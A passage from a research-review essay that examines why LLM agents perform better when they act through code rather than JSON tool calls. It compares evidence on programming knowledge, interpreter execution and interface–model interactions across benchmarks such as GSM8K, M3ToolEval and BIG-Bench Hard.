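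Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a similar result by altering code. In 3,331 experiments, they fine-tuned small models (up to 8 billion parameters) on programs with the spacing removed, the variables renamed or the comments shuffled, and on versions rewritten as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in prose. Damaging the structure lowered performance more than damaging names and comments. On tasks other than code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, while the prose steps generally did worst. The gains on those tasks came more from visible steps and branches than from any real programming language.

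The kind of code a model trains on also matters. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) found that fine-tuning on moderately complex programs improved reasoning most, and that some selections of code gave no benefit or made a model worse. Repositories mostly contain finished programs, with little trace of the planning and corrections that produced them. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) trained a model on reconstructed records of how projects might have been developed, instead of on the raw files. The model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, rose from 34.76 to 37.20 percent, or four more problems out of 164.

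These studies weaken the broad claim that code makes models better thinkers. They provide less evidence about agents, because in most of their tests the model only answers a question and has nothing to act on. A model could become much better at operating a computer by reading Python, even if it learned nothing about geometry from it.

### Formats can be taught

A familiar format gives a model a lasting advantage only if other formats are hard to learn, and they don't seem to be. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model called Lynx to use tools, and it scored more than 26 points above Alpaca, a comparable model without that training, and came close to GPT-3.5. If a company can close the gap between JSON and Python with a modest amount of training, the gap is due more to the company's past training choices than to code itself.

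Models also need some training to act in code. Wang and colleagues collected 7,139 records of agents working in Python, choosing many in which the agent made a mistake and then fixed it. They trained Mistral 7B on these records and ordinary conversations. On agent tasks unlike those in the training data, the trained model succeeded 32.4 percent of the time when acting in code, compared with 9.7 percent for the standard instruction-tuned version. Mistral needed these examples before it could apply much of whatever it had learned about Python in pretraining to agent tasks.

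The training also carried over to another format. Mistral's score on MiniWoB++, a set of small computer tasks with actions written as text, rose from 0.5 to 46.2 percent, though none of the new agent records used text actions. If practice in one format improves performance in another this much, a large part of what an agent learns is independent of the format.

This objection is strongest for syntax, which a model can learn from a few thousand examples. It is weaker for libraries, because a few thousand tool calls could not teach a model everything it knows about pandas, and the model could not use most of that knowledge through a short list of tools anyway. In a demonstration, Wang and colleagues' trained Mistral model downloaded a table, fitted a statistical model and drew charts with three standard Python libraries, without any examples in the prompt. Some of its training records had used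 pandas, but 7,139 records could have covered only a small part of what these libraries do.

### What else a stronger model has

Code's lead over JSON tended to widen with more capable models in M3ToolEval, but better programming may not be the reason. GPT-4 also follows instructions more closely than Llama 2, keeps track of longer prompts and makes better plans. Wang and colleagues attribute the open models' low scores to weak problem solving and trouble with complex instructions. Any test that swaps in a weaker model, including one with Voyager, would have the same difficulty separating programming knowledge from other abilities.

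A fairer test changes only what one model knows about programming. Rare programming languages allow this by removing familiarity. A separate group, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), added knowledge instead in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*. They reasoned that a function call resembles one step of an agent, because both involve some context, a call, a result computed elsewhere, and then work that depends on the result. They removed functions from 968 Python projects and trained models to fill them back in from the surrounding code. They then gave these models, and copies that had skipped this step, the same training as coding agents.

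The extra training helped with more than code. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 7.3 percent on τ-bench, a test of tool use in simulated customer service, with the extra training and 3.4 percent without it. On BFCL, a test of function calling, it scored 18.2 percent with the training and 15.8 percent without it. The model also recovered from errors more often, successfully finishing 28.8 percent of the coding runs in which it encountered an error message, compared with 24.8 percent for the copy without the extra training.

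Wang, Liang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call this direct evidence that code teaches models how to use tools, since the added data contained no tool use. The training examples also included explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, and in tests on coding tasks these explanations accounted for about half of the improvement. None of their ablations gave a model the same amount of extra training on ordinary prose. Part of the benefit also came from restoring skills that the model had lost when it was trained as a coding agent. Even with the extra stage, its BFCL score stayed below the 23.2 percent it had before any of this training.

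If the effect is real, it also makes the comparison between interfaces harder to interpret. Training on more Python may make a model better at structured calls as well as at code. Its programming knowledge would then raise both scores but might not widen the gap between them.

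## The case that running programs and using existing software brings the gain

A model can produce a correct method for solving a problem and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps. Some researchers think code helps mostly because the interpreter carries out the steps instead, reports errors and lets the model use existing software. On this view, a model that wrote equally good programs but couldn't run them would gain very little.

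Researchers can test whether running programs brings the gain by having a model write a program and then work out the output itself. If the model scores lower this way than when a computer runs the same program, the difference is due to execution.

### Programs for school arithmetic

In PAL, a method introduced in 2022, the model writes a program and Python does the arithmetic. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, this scored only 6.4 points higher than reasoning in prose. Half the numbers in that test are between 0 and 8, and a model can often handle those without help. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex's score fell from 65.6 to 23.1 percent when it reasoned in prose, but only from 72.0 to 61.2 percent when it wrote programs. The researchers compared prose answers to the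 original and harder versions of 25 questions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 pairs, which suggests that the model mostly failed at the arithmetic.

However, the harder version favours programs. Gao and colleagues worked out only 50 of the 1,319 new answers by hand. They got the rest by putting the large number into a program that PAL had written for the original question. Some of the new questions also make no sense. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the model has to find how many are yellow. A program returns a negative number without raising an error, and the answer key counts it as correct.

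Exact arithmetic seems to account for only part of Python's benefit. When earlier researchers gave Codex a calculator for the sums in its prose, its GSM8K score rose by 2.3 points, a little over a third of the gain from programs. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from writing the solution as a program. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names such as `bagel_cost` with single letters in their example programs, the average score on mathematical problems fell from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, below the 63.1 percent for prose. The meaning of variable names doesn't affect how Python runs a program, so the names must have helped the model write it.

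The benefit also depended on the model. Gao and colleagues compared three successive OpenAI models that, unlike Codex, were trained mainly on ordinary language:

| Model | Solved with programs (%) | Solved in prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 65.8 | 46.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.8 | 65.3 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the first model's low score with programs to weak coding ability. The second model gained 18.9 points from programs, while the third gained only 4.5, mainly because it was much better at solving the problems in prose. An interpreter is most useful to a model that can write the program but can't reliably do the calculation.

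### The model as its own interpreter

Gao and colleagues also had Codex write a program and then give the answer itself. It solved 23.2 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 72.0 percent when Python ran the program and 19.7 percent when it answered without any reasoning. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the interpreter. But the test removed more than the interpreter, because Codex had to answer straight after the code without writing down intermediate values.

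Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, tested the two separately. They had designed their method for problems that Python can only partly solve, such as which holiday falls 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024. In shortened form, the model might write:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

start = valentines_day(2024)
answer = holiday_on(start + timedelta(days=314))
```

Neither `valentines_day` nor `holiday_on` exists. When Python fails on a line, the harness has the model predict the result, and Python continues from there. The model supplies the date of Valentine's Day, Python counts the days, and the model identifies 24 December as Christmas Eve. The combined method answered this question correctly every time, while GPT-4 reasoning in prose did so 35 percent of the time.

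The researchers tested text-davinci-003 on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. In some runs, the model had to simulate the whole program, either writing down each variable's value as it went or giving only the final answer.

| Method | All 23 tasks (%) | Algorithmic tasks (%) | Language tasks (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 72 | 71 | 74 | 63 |
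| Program run by Python alone | 48 | 80 | 18 | 71 |
| Program simulated, with working | 63 | 58 | 68 | 45 |
| Program simulated, answer only | 57 | 50 | 63 | 22 |
| Python where possible, model elsewhere | 84 | 95 | 74 | 71 |

When the model gave only an answer, it scored 22 percent on GSM8K, close to what Gao and colleagues found. Letting it write down its working raised the score to 45 percent, so their test overstated the importance of the interpreter. Running the program in Python still added 26 points.

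Python alone did badly on the language tasks, because functions for tasks such as detecting sarcasm are hard to write. The combined method did no better on these tasks than reasoning in prose. The interpreter also made less difference with a stronger model. In a test without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 82 percent on BIG-Bench Hard when it could run its code and 75 percent when it had to simulate running it.

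Even better models still benefit from an interpreter when the calculations are harder. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave six models 40 kinds of problem, including long arithmetic, graph searches and scheduling-like optimisation. The models solved 17.21 percent in prose and almost the same share, 17.37 percent, when they wrote a program and reasoned through its execution themselves. When Python ran the same programs, the score rose to 48.84 percent.

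Running a program helps when the program is right and the model would have simulated it wrongly. Simulation helps when the program is wrong or crashes but the model reaches the right answer anyway. The gain from running the program is therefore

P(program right, simulation wrong) − P(program wrong, simulation right) = 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points.

The second term shows that the models rarely made up for a bad program by reasoning about it. All the problems had a single correct answer that a program could compute, and most of the six models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, were well behind the frontier. Tong and colleagues report that the results generally held in a smaller test with frontier models. The Python programs could also use five libraries, including PuLP, which connects to ready-made optimisation software. Some of the gain may therefore come from existing software as well as from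 exact execution of the model's own code.

### Errors and second attempts

PAL ran each program once, so the model couldn't respond to an error or an implausible result. ChatGPT's code interpreter, which OpenAI released the following year, let the model respond to both. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how it used this ability on MATH, a set of competition problems, in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. Allowing one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points over allowing none. Accuracy rose further, to 69.69 percent, when there was no limit on how often the model could run code. The model often wrote a few lines, then changed its approach after seeing the result.

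They then told the model to check its answer and correct it if necessary. Checking by running more code raised accuracy to 73.54 percent, while checking in words lowered it slightly, to 69.29 percent. The model was asked to take a second look in both cases, but only the code check helped. A model that checks a calculation in words can easily repeat its mistake, whereas a program might test the answer by substituting it back into the original equation.

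Checking with code added 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry, where many problems depend on a diagram. To reach the study's best-known result, 84.32 percent, Zhou and colleagues also had the model solve each problem 16 times and then took a vote, giving more weight to answers that had passed the check. The library the model used most was SymPy, which solves equations symbolically, so the model also relied on algebra software that people had spent years developing.

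In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models on a puzzle that involves reconstructing a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of zeros and ones, each labelled with the formula's output. To find the next term, it must first cancel the effect of the known terms in every row. The method stays the same as the formula grows, but the calculation gets longer.

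With 15 known terms and no tools, Sol 5.6 solved all ten puzzles and Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved 3 out of 100. When they could run code, Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus 49 out of 50. In a further test with two smaller Qwen models, the researchers let each model solve one step with a program, then left the program and its output in the prompt but stopped the model from running anything. Even with the working program in view and three chances to revise its answer, neither model got more than 0.4 percent of the next steps right.

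Being able to retry mattered more for the weaker, smaller Qwen model. With 127 known terms, it needed several rounds of running and correcting programs, while the larger model often needed to run only one. Koplow and colleagues designed the puzzle to require a long, exact calculation, so it shows how much execution can help when a task leaves little room for estimates or shortcuts.

### What a plain computer adds

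Agents usually have to make decisions as well as calculate. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on multi-step tasks that involve software products, with and without a tool for running code. The tool helped most when the agent had to fetch all the data, filter it by several conditions or add it up. It helped less when the agent had to choose the right record, decide where a boundary lay or put actions in the right order.

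Cheng and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, on tasks that don't ask for a program. They gave each model a virtual Linux computer with Python, some standard scientific libraries and internet access. The model could use the bash shell, a file editor and a command to finish. It could take up to 100 turns and install any software. They compared its answers with those it gave to the same questions without a computer.

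The mathematics questions came from AIME, an American competition for school students, and the physics questions came from university courses. The chemistry and biomedicine questions were multiple-choice. In the long-document tasks, the model had to combine information from reports totaling about 100,000 tokens per question. The instruction-following tasks set precise rules for a piece of writing, such as its exact length. The table gives each model's score with the computer and, in brackets, the change from its score without one.

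| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.2 (+6.6) | 52.5 (+5.8) | 84.4 (+1.1) | 38.0 (+1.0) | 61.8 (+1.3) | 72.0 (+12.7) |
| GPT-5 | 97.9 (+10.1) | 45.8 (+4.8) | 81.6 (+0.5) | 49.0 (−6.8) | 66.8 (+0.5) | 78.3 (+7.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.7 (+7.9) | 45.2 (+7.6) | 77.8 (+1.1) | 41.6 (+2.8) | 63.8 (+3.0) | 74.7 (+14.4) |
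| MiniMax-M2 | 76.3 (+5.0) | 35.8 (+5.5) | 68.4 (+14.4) | 28.2 (+2.0) | 58.5 (+6.2) | 61.3 (−11.7) |
| Kimi K2 | 94.4 (+4.2) | 42.3 (+1.7) | 77.6 (+3.2) | 35.4 (−5.0) | 61.8 (+1.5) | 68.7 (+3.7) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41.5 (+15.5) | 28.9 (+5.0) | 54.0 (+5.3) | 18.2 (+3.8) | 23.9 (−0.7) | 40.3 (+5.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.5 (−13.5) | 25.6 (+2.7) | 49.3 (−7.1) | 9.4 (−0.8) | 10.5 (+1.9) | 29.0 (−4.7) |

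Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons, and physics was the only subject in which every model improved. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Claude's gain in chemistry, for example, was five questions out of 450. Some losses were large. GPT-5 got about 34 fewer biomedicine questions right out of 500, and MiniMax-M2 failed about 35 more of the 300 instruction-following tasks. Cheng and colleagues overlook these losses when they write that strong models benefited consistently in every subject.

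In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names. It installed a chemistry library called RDKit, which failed because of a conflict with another library. After reading the error, the model installed Java and OPSIN, a program chemists had already written to convert chemical names into molecular structures. It used OPSIN to get the structures by turn 18.

In a long-document task, a model searched reports for the word "infringement" with `grep`, printed the lines around a promising match and wrote a short script to extract the industries involved. In an instruction-following task, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. It wrote a script to check its first attempt, whose sentences were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and used "the" twice. It then used a program to combine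 sentence templates and found 363 sets that met both conditions.

Cheng and colleagues chose these examples to show the method working, but they also counted how often models used the computer in different ways. The six stronger models ran substantial calculations in 43.4 percent of their mathematics turns. They downloaded software or other outside material in 18.4 percent of their chemistry turns, more than in any other subject. The models' runs were shortest in biomedicine, at 6.5 turns on average, and the results there were the least consistent. Medical questions often depend on recalling a fact or judging symptoms, which left no obvious calculation to run.

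Existing software also let the models produce things they could not have made as text alone. In demonstrations, an agent used free software libraries to make a conference poster, a piano recording and an 11-second birthday video. Cheng and colleagues admit that the video was simple and the music lacked expression.

### Other explanations for the gains

Giving models a computer changed several things at once, so running programs may not account for all of the improvement. Models with a computer may simply have done more thinking. Cheng and colleagues gave a whole run with the computer the same token limit as a single answer without one, except in the long-document tasks. But most answers without a computer stayed far below that limit, so runs with one could still have used many more tokens.

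The token counts for four of the models show that extra tokens can't explain every gain. With the computer, Kimi K2's average use per mathematics problem fell from 25,700 to 14,900 tokens, yet its score rose by 4.2 points. MiniMax-M2 also used slightly fewer tokens and gained 5.0 points. But Qwen3-Coder, which had the largest gain of all, used about four times as many tokens in mathematics with the computer as without it. DeepSeek used about six times as many when following instructions, where it gained 14.4 points. These two models might have improved without a computer if they had used more tokens for reasoning. Using more tokens didn't always help, though, since MiniMax-M2 doubled its use on the same instruction-following tasks and did much worse.

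Internet access could also explain the gain. Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions to make published answers harder to find and checked a sample of runs by hand. But they didn't report a test with the internet switched off, so their results don't distinguish what models looked up from what they computed. The chemistry example needed both internet access and code execution, because the model had to download OPSIN before running it.

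The prompt may explain some of the losses. It required models to write and run code, and it forbade them to work out the answer in words and then put it in a program. These rules could help in mathematics, but they make little sense for a multiple-choice question about a disease. GPT-5 might have lost fewer points in biomedicine if it had been allowed to answer without running code.

The long-document results also call for caution. Claude scored 60.5 percent with the documents in the prompt and no computer, and 61.8 percent with a computer and the documents in files. When it had the computer but the documents stayed in the prompt, it scored only 11.9 percent, perhaps because the run used up its token limit. Most of the difference between the two computer scores therefore came from this drop rather than from a benefit of files. The clearer benefit was lower token use. Qwen3-Coder, for example,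 used about 13,000 tokens per question instead of 103,000, although its score fell slightly.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues compared giving a model a computer with giving it no tools. An agent with a calculator, a search tool and a chemistry tool, each called in JSON, might have made many of the same gains. The results show that access to a computer helps capable models with many kinds of task, but they don't show how much of the benefit depends on using it through code.

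### Teaching a small model to use the computer

Qwen3-4B had the same computer as the other models but used it badly. Cheng and colleagues describe the model as wandering. It averaged 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the others, and only 2.9 percent of its turns involved substantial calculations.

They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The tasks were questions about articles, stories, exam texts and other documents. The researchers put the documents in files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to search for them. They rewarded only the final answer and didn't show the model how to use the computer.

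After training, Qwen3-4B's scores with the computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3 percent in mathematics and from 49.3 to 63.3 percent in chemistry. The model now did better with the computer than without it in all six subjects. It needed only 7.0 turns on average, and the share of turns with substantial calculations rose to 7.2 percent.

The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same kind of tasks but without a computer. Its mathematics score with a computer barely changed, reaching 33.1 percent. The first copy's improvement therefore came more from practice with the computer than from the questions. Some of that improvement carried over to work without a computer, where the first copy's mathematics score rose from 46.0 to 51.0 percent. The first copy also checked its reasoning more often in its written answers.

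Qwen3-Coder, which already used the computer well, gained less from the same training. Its long-document score rose from 23.9 to 36.1 percent, but its mathematics score rose by only 1.2 points, and it did slightly worse in biomedicine and instruction following.

Training on software engineering tasks didn't have the same effect on Qwen3-4B. A copy that Cheng and colleagues trained this way solved 17.4 percent of the problems in a standard software engineering test, up from 11.2 percent. But it still did worse in mathematics with the computer than without it, scoring 36.5 percent compared with 47.5 percent.

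## The case that interface and knowledge only pay off together

On a fourth view, an expressive interface and programming knowledge are complements, so each helps more when the other is present. This would explain why loops and variables helped GPT-4 on M3ToolEval but not Claude Instant 1, and why Qwen3-4B did worse in mathematics with a computer until Cheng and colleagues trained it to use one. It would also mean that the gain can't be divided into fixed shares for interface and knowledge, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that loops and variables let a model draw on what it already knows about programming.

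### Dividing the gain

Let S(m, i) be the percentage of tasks that model m solves through interface i. Testing a weak and a strong model with both JSON and code gives four scores, from which one can calculate:

- interface effect for model m = S(m, code) − S(m, JSON)
- model effect for interface i = S(strong, i) − S(weak, i)
- interaction = interface effect for the strong model − interface effect for the weak model

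If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up, and each cause has a definite share of the total. A positive interaction means the causes are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes, each partly making up for a lack of the other.

The M3ToolEval scores of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 give a positive interaction:

| | JSON (%) | Code (%) | Interface effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
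| Llama 2 70B | 3.7 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 (1106-preview) | 52.4 | 74.4 | 22.0 |
| Model effect (points) | 48.7 | 63.4 | Interaction: 14.7 |

Moving from Llama with JSON to GPT-4 with code adds 70.7 points. If the interface changes first, it accounts for 7.3 of those points and the model for 63.4. If the model changes first, the interface accounts for 22.0 points and the model for 48.7. The interface's share is therefore 10 or 31 percent, depending on the order, because the extra gain from combining the two changes is credited to whichever comes second.

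Economists often meet the same problem. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend averaging over every possible order. With n causes, the contribution of cause j is

C(j) = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [f(s and j) − f(s)],

where the sum runs over every set s of the other causes, k is the number of causes in that set, and f is the outcome. With two causes, both weights are one half:

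- interface: (7.3 + 22.0) / 2 = 14.65 points
- model: (63.4 + 48.7) / 2 = 56.05 points

These add up to 70.7. The rule comes from game theory, where it divides joint winnings among players. It ignores the order in which causes are added, and it gives no points to a cause that never changes the outcome. It also splits the interaction equally, giving 7.35 points to each side. The equal split is a convention for treating causes alike, and the four scores don't show that half of the interaction belongs to the interface.

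The two orders also answer different practical questions. A company that uses GPT-4 with code and is considering a return to JSON needs to know that it would lose 22.0 points, while a company that uses Llama with JSON needs to know that it would gain 7.3 points from code. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split among philosophers. Some measure a cause by how necessary it was, and others by how close it came to being sufficient. A forest fire can't burn without oxygen, for example, but lightning comes much closer to being sufficient for one. Baron and colleagues conclude that causation between particular events doesn't come in degrees at all. They accept that one kind of cause can be stronger than another across a population, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. Even there, a percentage means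 little unless it's clear which question it answers.

Studies of whole harnesses face the same choice of where to count the interaction. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the harness for 12 percent, the interaction between the two for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. They group the interaction with the harness and report that together these account for about a quarter of the variance. They could equally have grouped it with the model, raising the model's share to 70 percent.

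Separating execution from expressiveness would make the calculation harder, because three causes have eight combinations, including odd ones such as an expressive interface whose programs never run. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did a similar calculation for five harness components, testing all 32 combinations. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, as complements do.

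### What the model's share contains

GPT-4 is also better than Llama 2 70B at planning, following instructions and much else, so its average lead of 56.05 points doesn't measure programming knowledge. It leads by 48.7 points with JSON, where neither model writes a program. The lead grows by 14.7 points with code, and that increase more plausibly reflects programming knowledge, though GPT-4's other strengths could also produce it.

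The interface's share also combines different effects, since it includes the arithmetic that Python did for the model and the advantage that a ten-turn limit gave to programs.

Two models can also benefit differently from the same training data. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on their records of agents working in Python. Mistral's M3ToolEval score rose from 0 to 12.2 percent, while Llama's stayed at 0. Llama did learn from the training, since its score on other unfamiliar agent tasks rose from 11.0 to 20.4 percent. One possible reason for the difference on M3ToolEval is that the researchers trained Llama on sequences of 4,096 tokens and Mistral on sequences of 16,384. Whatever the reason, Llama needed more than the Python interface and this training data to succeed on M3ToolEval.

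### Other models and other tasks

The division also depends on which models one compares. Wang and colleagues' results allow many other pairs, all on the same 82 tasks:

| Weaker and stronger model | Whole rise (points) | Interface, changed first | Interface, changed last | Average | Interface's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 | 70.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 14.65 | 21% |
| Lemur 70B and GPT-4 | 58.5 | −2.5 | 22.0 | 9.75 | 17% |
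| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) and GPT-4 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B and Claude Instant 1 | 17.0 | 7.3 | −11.0 | −1.85 | −11% |

The interface accounts for about half of the improvement when GPT-3.5 Turbo is used as the weaker model, and the interaction almost disappears. When Claude Instant 1 is used as the stronger model, the interface's contribution is negative.

Changing the tasks can reverse the interaction even when the models stay the same. On API-Bank, where each task needs only one call, code raised Llama 2 70B's score by 21.3 points and lowered GPT-4's by 6.0. The interaction is −27.3 points, compared with +14.7 on M3ToolEval. This is consistent with the idea that interface and knowledge help only in combination, since knowing how to write loops doesn't help with a single call. But GPT-4's apparent training in JSON calls would also explain the reversal.

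With newer models, dividing a gain into an interface share and a model share can give meaningless results. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, switching from JSON to code lowered GPT-4o's score from 81.9 to 55.0 percent but raised GPT-5.6-Terra's from 73.5 to 84.1. The gain from GPT-4o with JSON to Terra with code is only 2.2 points. Averaging over the two orders in which the interface and model can be changed attributes −8.15 points to the interface and +10.35 to the model.

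In *MedicalHarness*, scores on questions about long patient histories varied 0.64 times as much between harnesses as between models when the comparison included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when it included only the three models in the main results.

Studies also differ in what they count as variation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7 percent of the variance to the model and 0.3 percent to the harness. These shares are small because it analyzes results on individual coding tasks, where task difficulty accounts for far more of the variance. *MedicalHarness* averages over tasks first, which removes most of the variation due to difficulty, so its percentages aren't comparable.

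### Points or odds

An interaction between interface and knowledge can also come from the scoring scale. Llama 2 70B failed nearly every M3ToolEval task with JSON, and most were probably far beyond its ability. A modest advantage from code could only help it pass the few tasks it had almost solved. GPT-4 was close to success on many more, so the same advantage could raise its score more.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a scale that allows for this. In their model, the chance P that an agent solves a task follows

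log[P / (1 − P)] = ability of the model + ability of the harness − difficulty of the task.

Although the formula has no interaction term, on coding benchmarks it predicted the results of new pairings of known models and harnesses better than each task's average success rate did.

This scale removes most of the interaction in the M3ToolEval scores. Llama solved 3 tasks and failed 79 with JSON, and solved 9 and failed 73 with code, so code multiplied its odds of success by 3.2. GPT-4 went from 43 solved and 39 failed to 61 and 21, which multiplied its odds by 2.6, so by this measure code helped the weaker model slightly more. The counts are too small to be conclusive, since one more success for Llama with JSON would have lowered its figure to 2.4. The 14.7-point interaction is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 8 points if the four scores are treated as independent.

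Code's larger lead among stronger models is therefore weak evidence that interface and knowledge depend on each other. A reversal is better evidence, because rescaling the scores cannot turn a loss into a gain. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large reversal on 63 hard command-line tasks. Moving from the OpenHands harness to the leaner PI harness reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved from 36 to 19, but raised GPT-6 Astra's from 31 to 38.

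Both harnesses offer a shell, so the choice between code and JSON can't explain the reversal. Programming habits may explain part of it. PI sets no time limit on shell commands by default, and in 34 runs a final command never returned. GPT set a limit on most of its shell calls in PI. OpenHands sets limits itself, so omitting them does less harm there.

In this case, the harness substitutes for knowledge. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a simple command-line harness with a more elaborate one across ten models and found both patterns. When the task was to repair a reported fault, the elaborate harness mostly made up for weak models. On more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, only sufficiently capable models could reliably use its extra features. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also reports that average scores vary less between harnesses for higher-scoring models,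 the opposite of what one would expect if better models always gained more from a better harness.

### Whether "both matter" can be wrong

The fourth view may seem to fit any result, because its supporters can attribute better performance with code to knowledge and interface working together, and worse performance to a lack of knowledge. The view explains these results only if its supporters say beforehand which models should gain and on which tasks.

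Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a related claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They say they would be wrong if a test of every model in every harness showed scores varying more between models than between harnesses. *MedicalHarness* found this in all four of its task areas. But its models were open-weight ones with 26 to 120 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues could reply that these were not comparable frontier models, and the claim is hard to test if people can decide which models count after seeing the results.

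The four views imply different results for tests that researchers can run. The saved skills in the last row are programs or instructions that an agent stores from earlier tasks.

| Change | The interface brings the gain | Programming knowledge brings the gain | Execution and existing software bring the gain | They only pay off together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language becomes unfamiliar but keeps loops and variables | Most of the gain remains once the model has a manual | Most of the gain disappears, even for single calls | The gain remains if the model can write working programs and reach the same software | Long tasks lose most of their gain, and single calls lose little |
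| The same model switches from structured calls to code | Any model that can write valid programs gains, and gains more on longer tasks | The gain already appears in single calls and grows little with length | The gain shrinks if the structured tools include a calculator and the same software | Good programmers gain on long tasks, and poor ones gain little on any |
| A weaker model gets the same code interface | It gains about as much as a stronger one | It gains less in proportion to its programming ability | It may gain more if it can write the program but calculates badly | It gains almost nothing, or does worse, until it can program well enough |
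| The agent loses its saved skills | It fails more often when tasks build on earlier ones | It loses little, because it can write the programs again | It loses working programs that written advice can't replace | It loses a lot if it could combine the skills, and little if it couldn't |

The knowledge view and the fourth view are the hardest to tell apart, since both predict that an unfamiliar language will hurt performance. Limiting each action to a single call helps to separate them. Under that limit, Python should keep most of its advantage if familiarity alone produces the gain, and lose most of it if knowledge helps only when the interface is expressive.

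For a weaker model, the tasks must be easy enough that it solves a fair number with JSON. Otherwise, it may gain little from code because the tasks are too hard, and that will look like evidence that it can't program. The fourth view would be doubtful if models that program poorly gained as much from code on such tasks as models that program well, or if a model kept its full gain on long tasks in a language it had never seen.

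Giving a weak model a strong model's skill library would test this view against the one that credits execution. The programs in the library already work, so if running them matters most, the weak model should improve a great deal. If interface and knowledge help only when combined, it should improve only on tasks that a single saved program can finish, because longer tasks require it to choose and combine several programs.

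## What happens when the programming language is unfamiliar

Brainfuck, a language with only eight symbols, can express the same computations as Python, but models are trained on far more Python. Replacing a familiar language with a rare one that can compute the same things is therefore the best available test of whether code's advantage comes from the interface or from programming knowledge learned in training. If it comes from the interface, most of the advantage should survive the change. The test is less reliable if the languages also differ in other ways, such as how much a programmer can express in one line.

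### Python against small query languages

Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, ran an early version of this test with GPT-3.5. The model had to turn English requests into short programs that looked up facts about geography, searched a social network or added events to a calendar. Each of these datasets came with its own small query language, and the researchers built a Python equivalent. To find the height of the highest point in the largest state, the geography language uses one nested expression:

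```
answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))
```

The Python version takes two steps:

```python
biggest = max(geo_model.states, key=lambda state: state.size)
return biggest.high_point.elevation
```

The prompt always contained ten solved examples. In some runs it also contained a description of the domain, which listed the available functions and their arguments. The table shows the share of calendar requests the model got right when the requests combined operations in ways the examples had not.

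| | Without a description (%) | With a description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built language | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| Python | 28.0 | 66.7 |

In their summary, Bogin and colleagues give the lowest and highest scores as 7.9 and 66.5 percent. Switching to Python alone added 20.7 points, and adding the description alone added 13.4. Together they added 59.4 points, 25.3 more than the sum of their separate gains. This is likely because public code contains many programs that define functions and then use them, so the model could use a list of Python functions.

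If Python did well because it is common, more popular languages should do better than rarer ones. Bogin and colleagues tested this on the geography questions, with a description in every prompt. They estimated each language's popularity from the Stack, a large public collection of code.

| Language | Share of the Stack (%) | Ordinary questions correct (%) | New combinations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
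| JavaScript | 19.6 | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| SQL | 4.9 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| Python | 2.5 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| Scala | 0.1 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| Purpose-built language | – | 61.9 | 56.7 |

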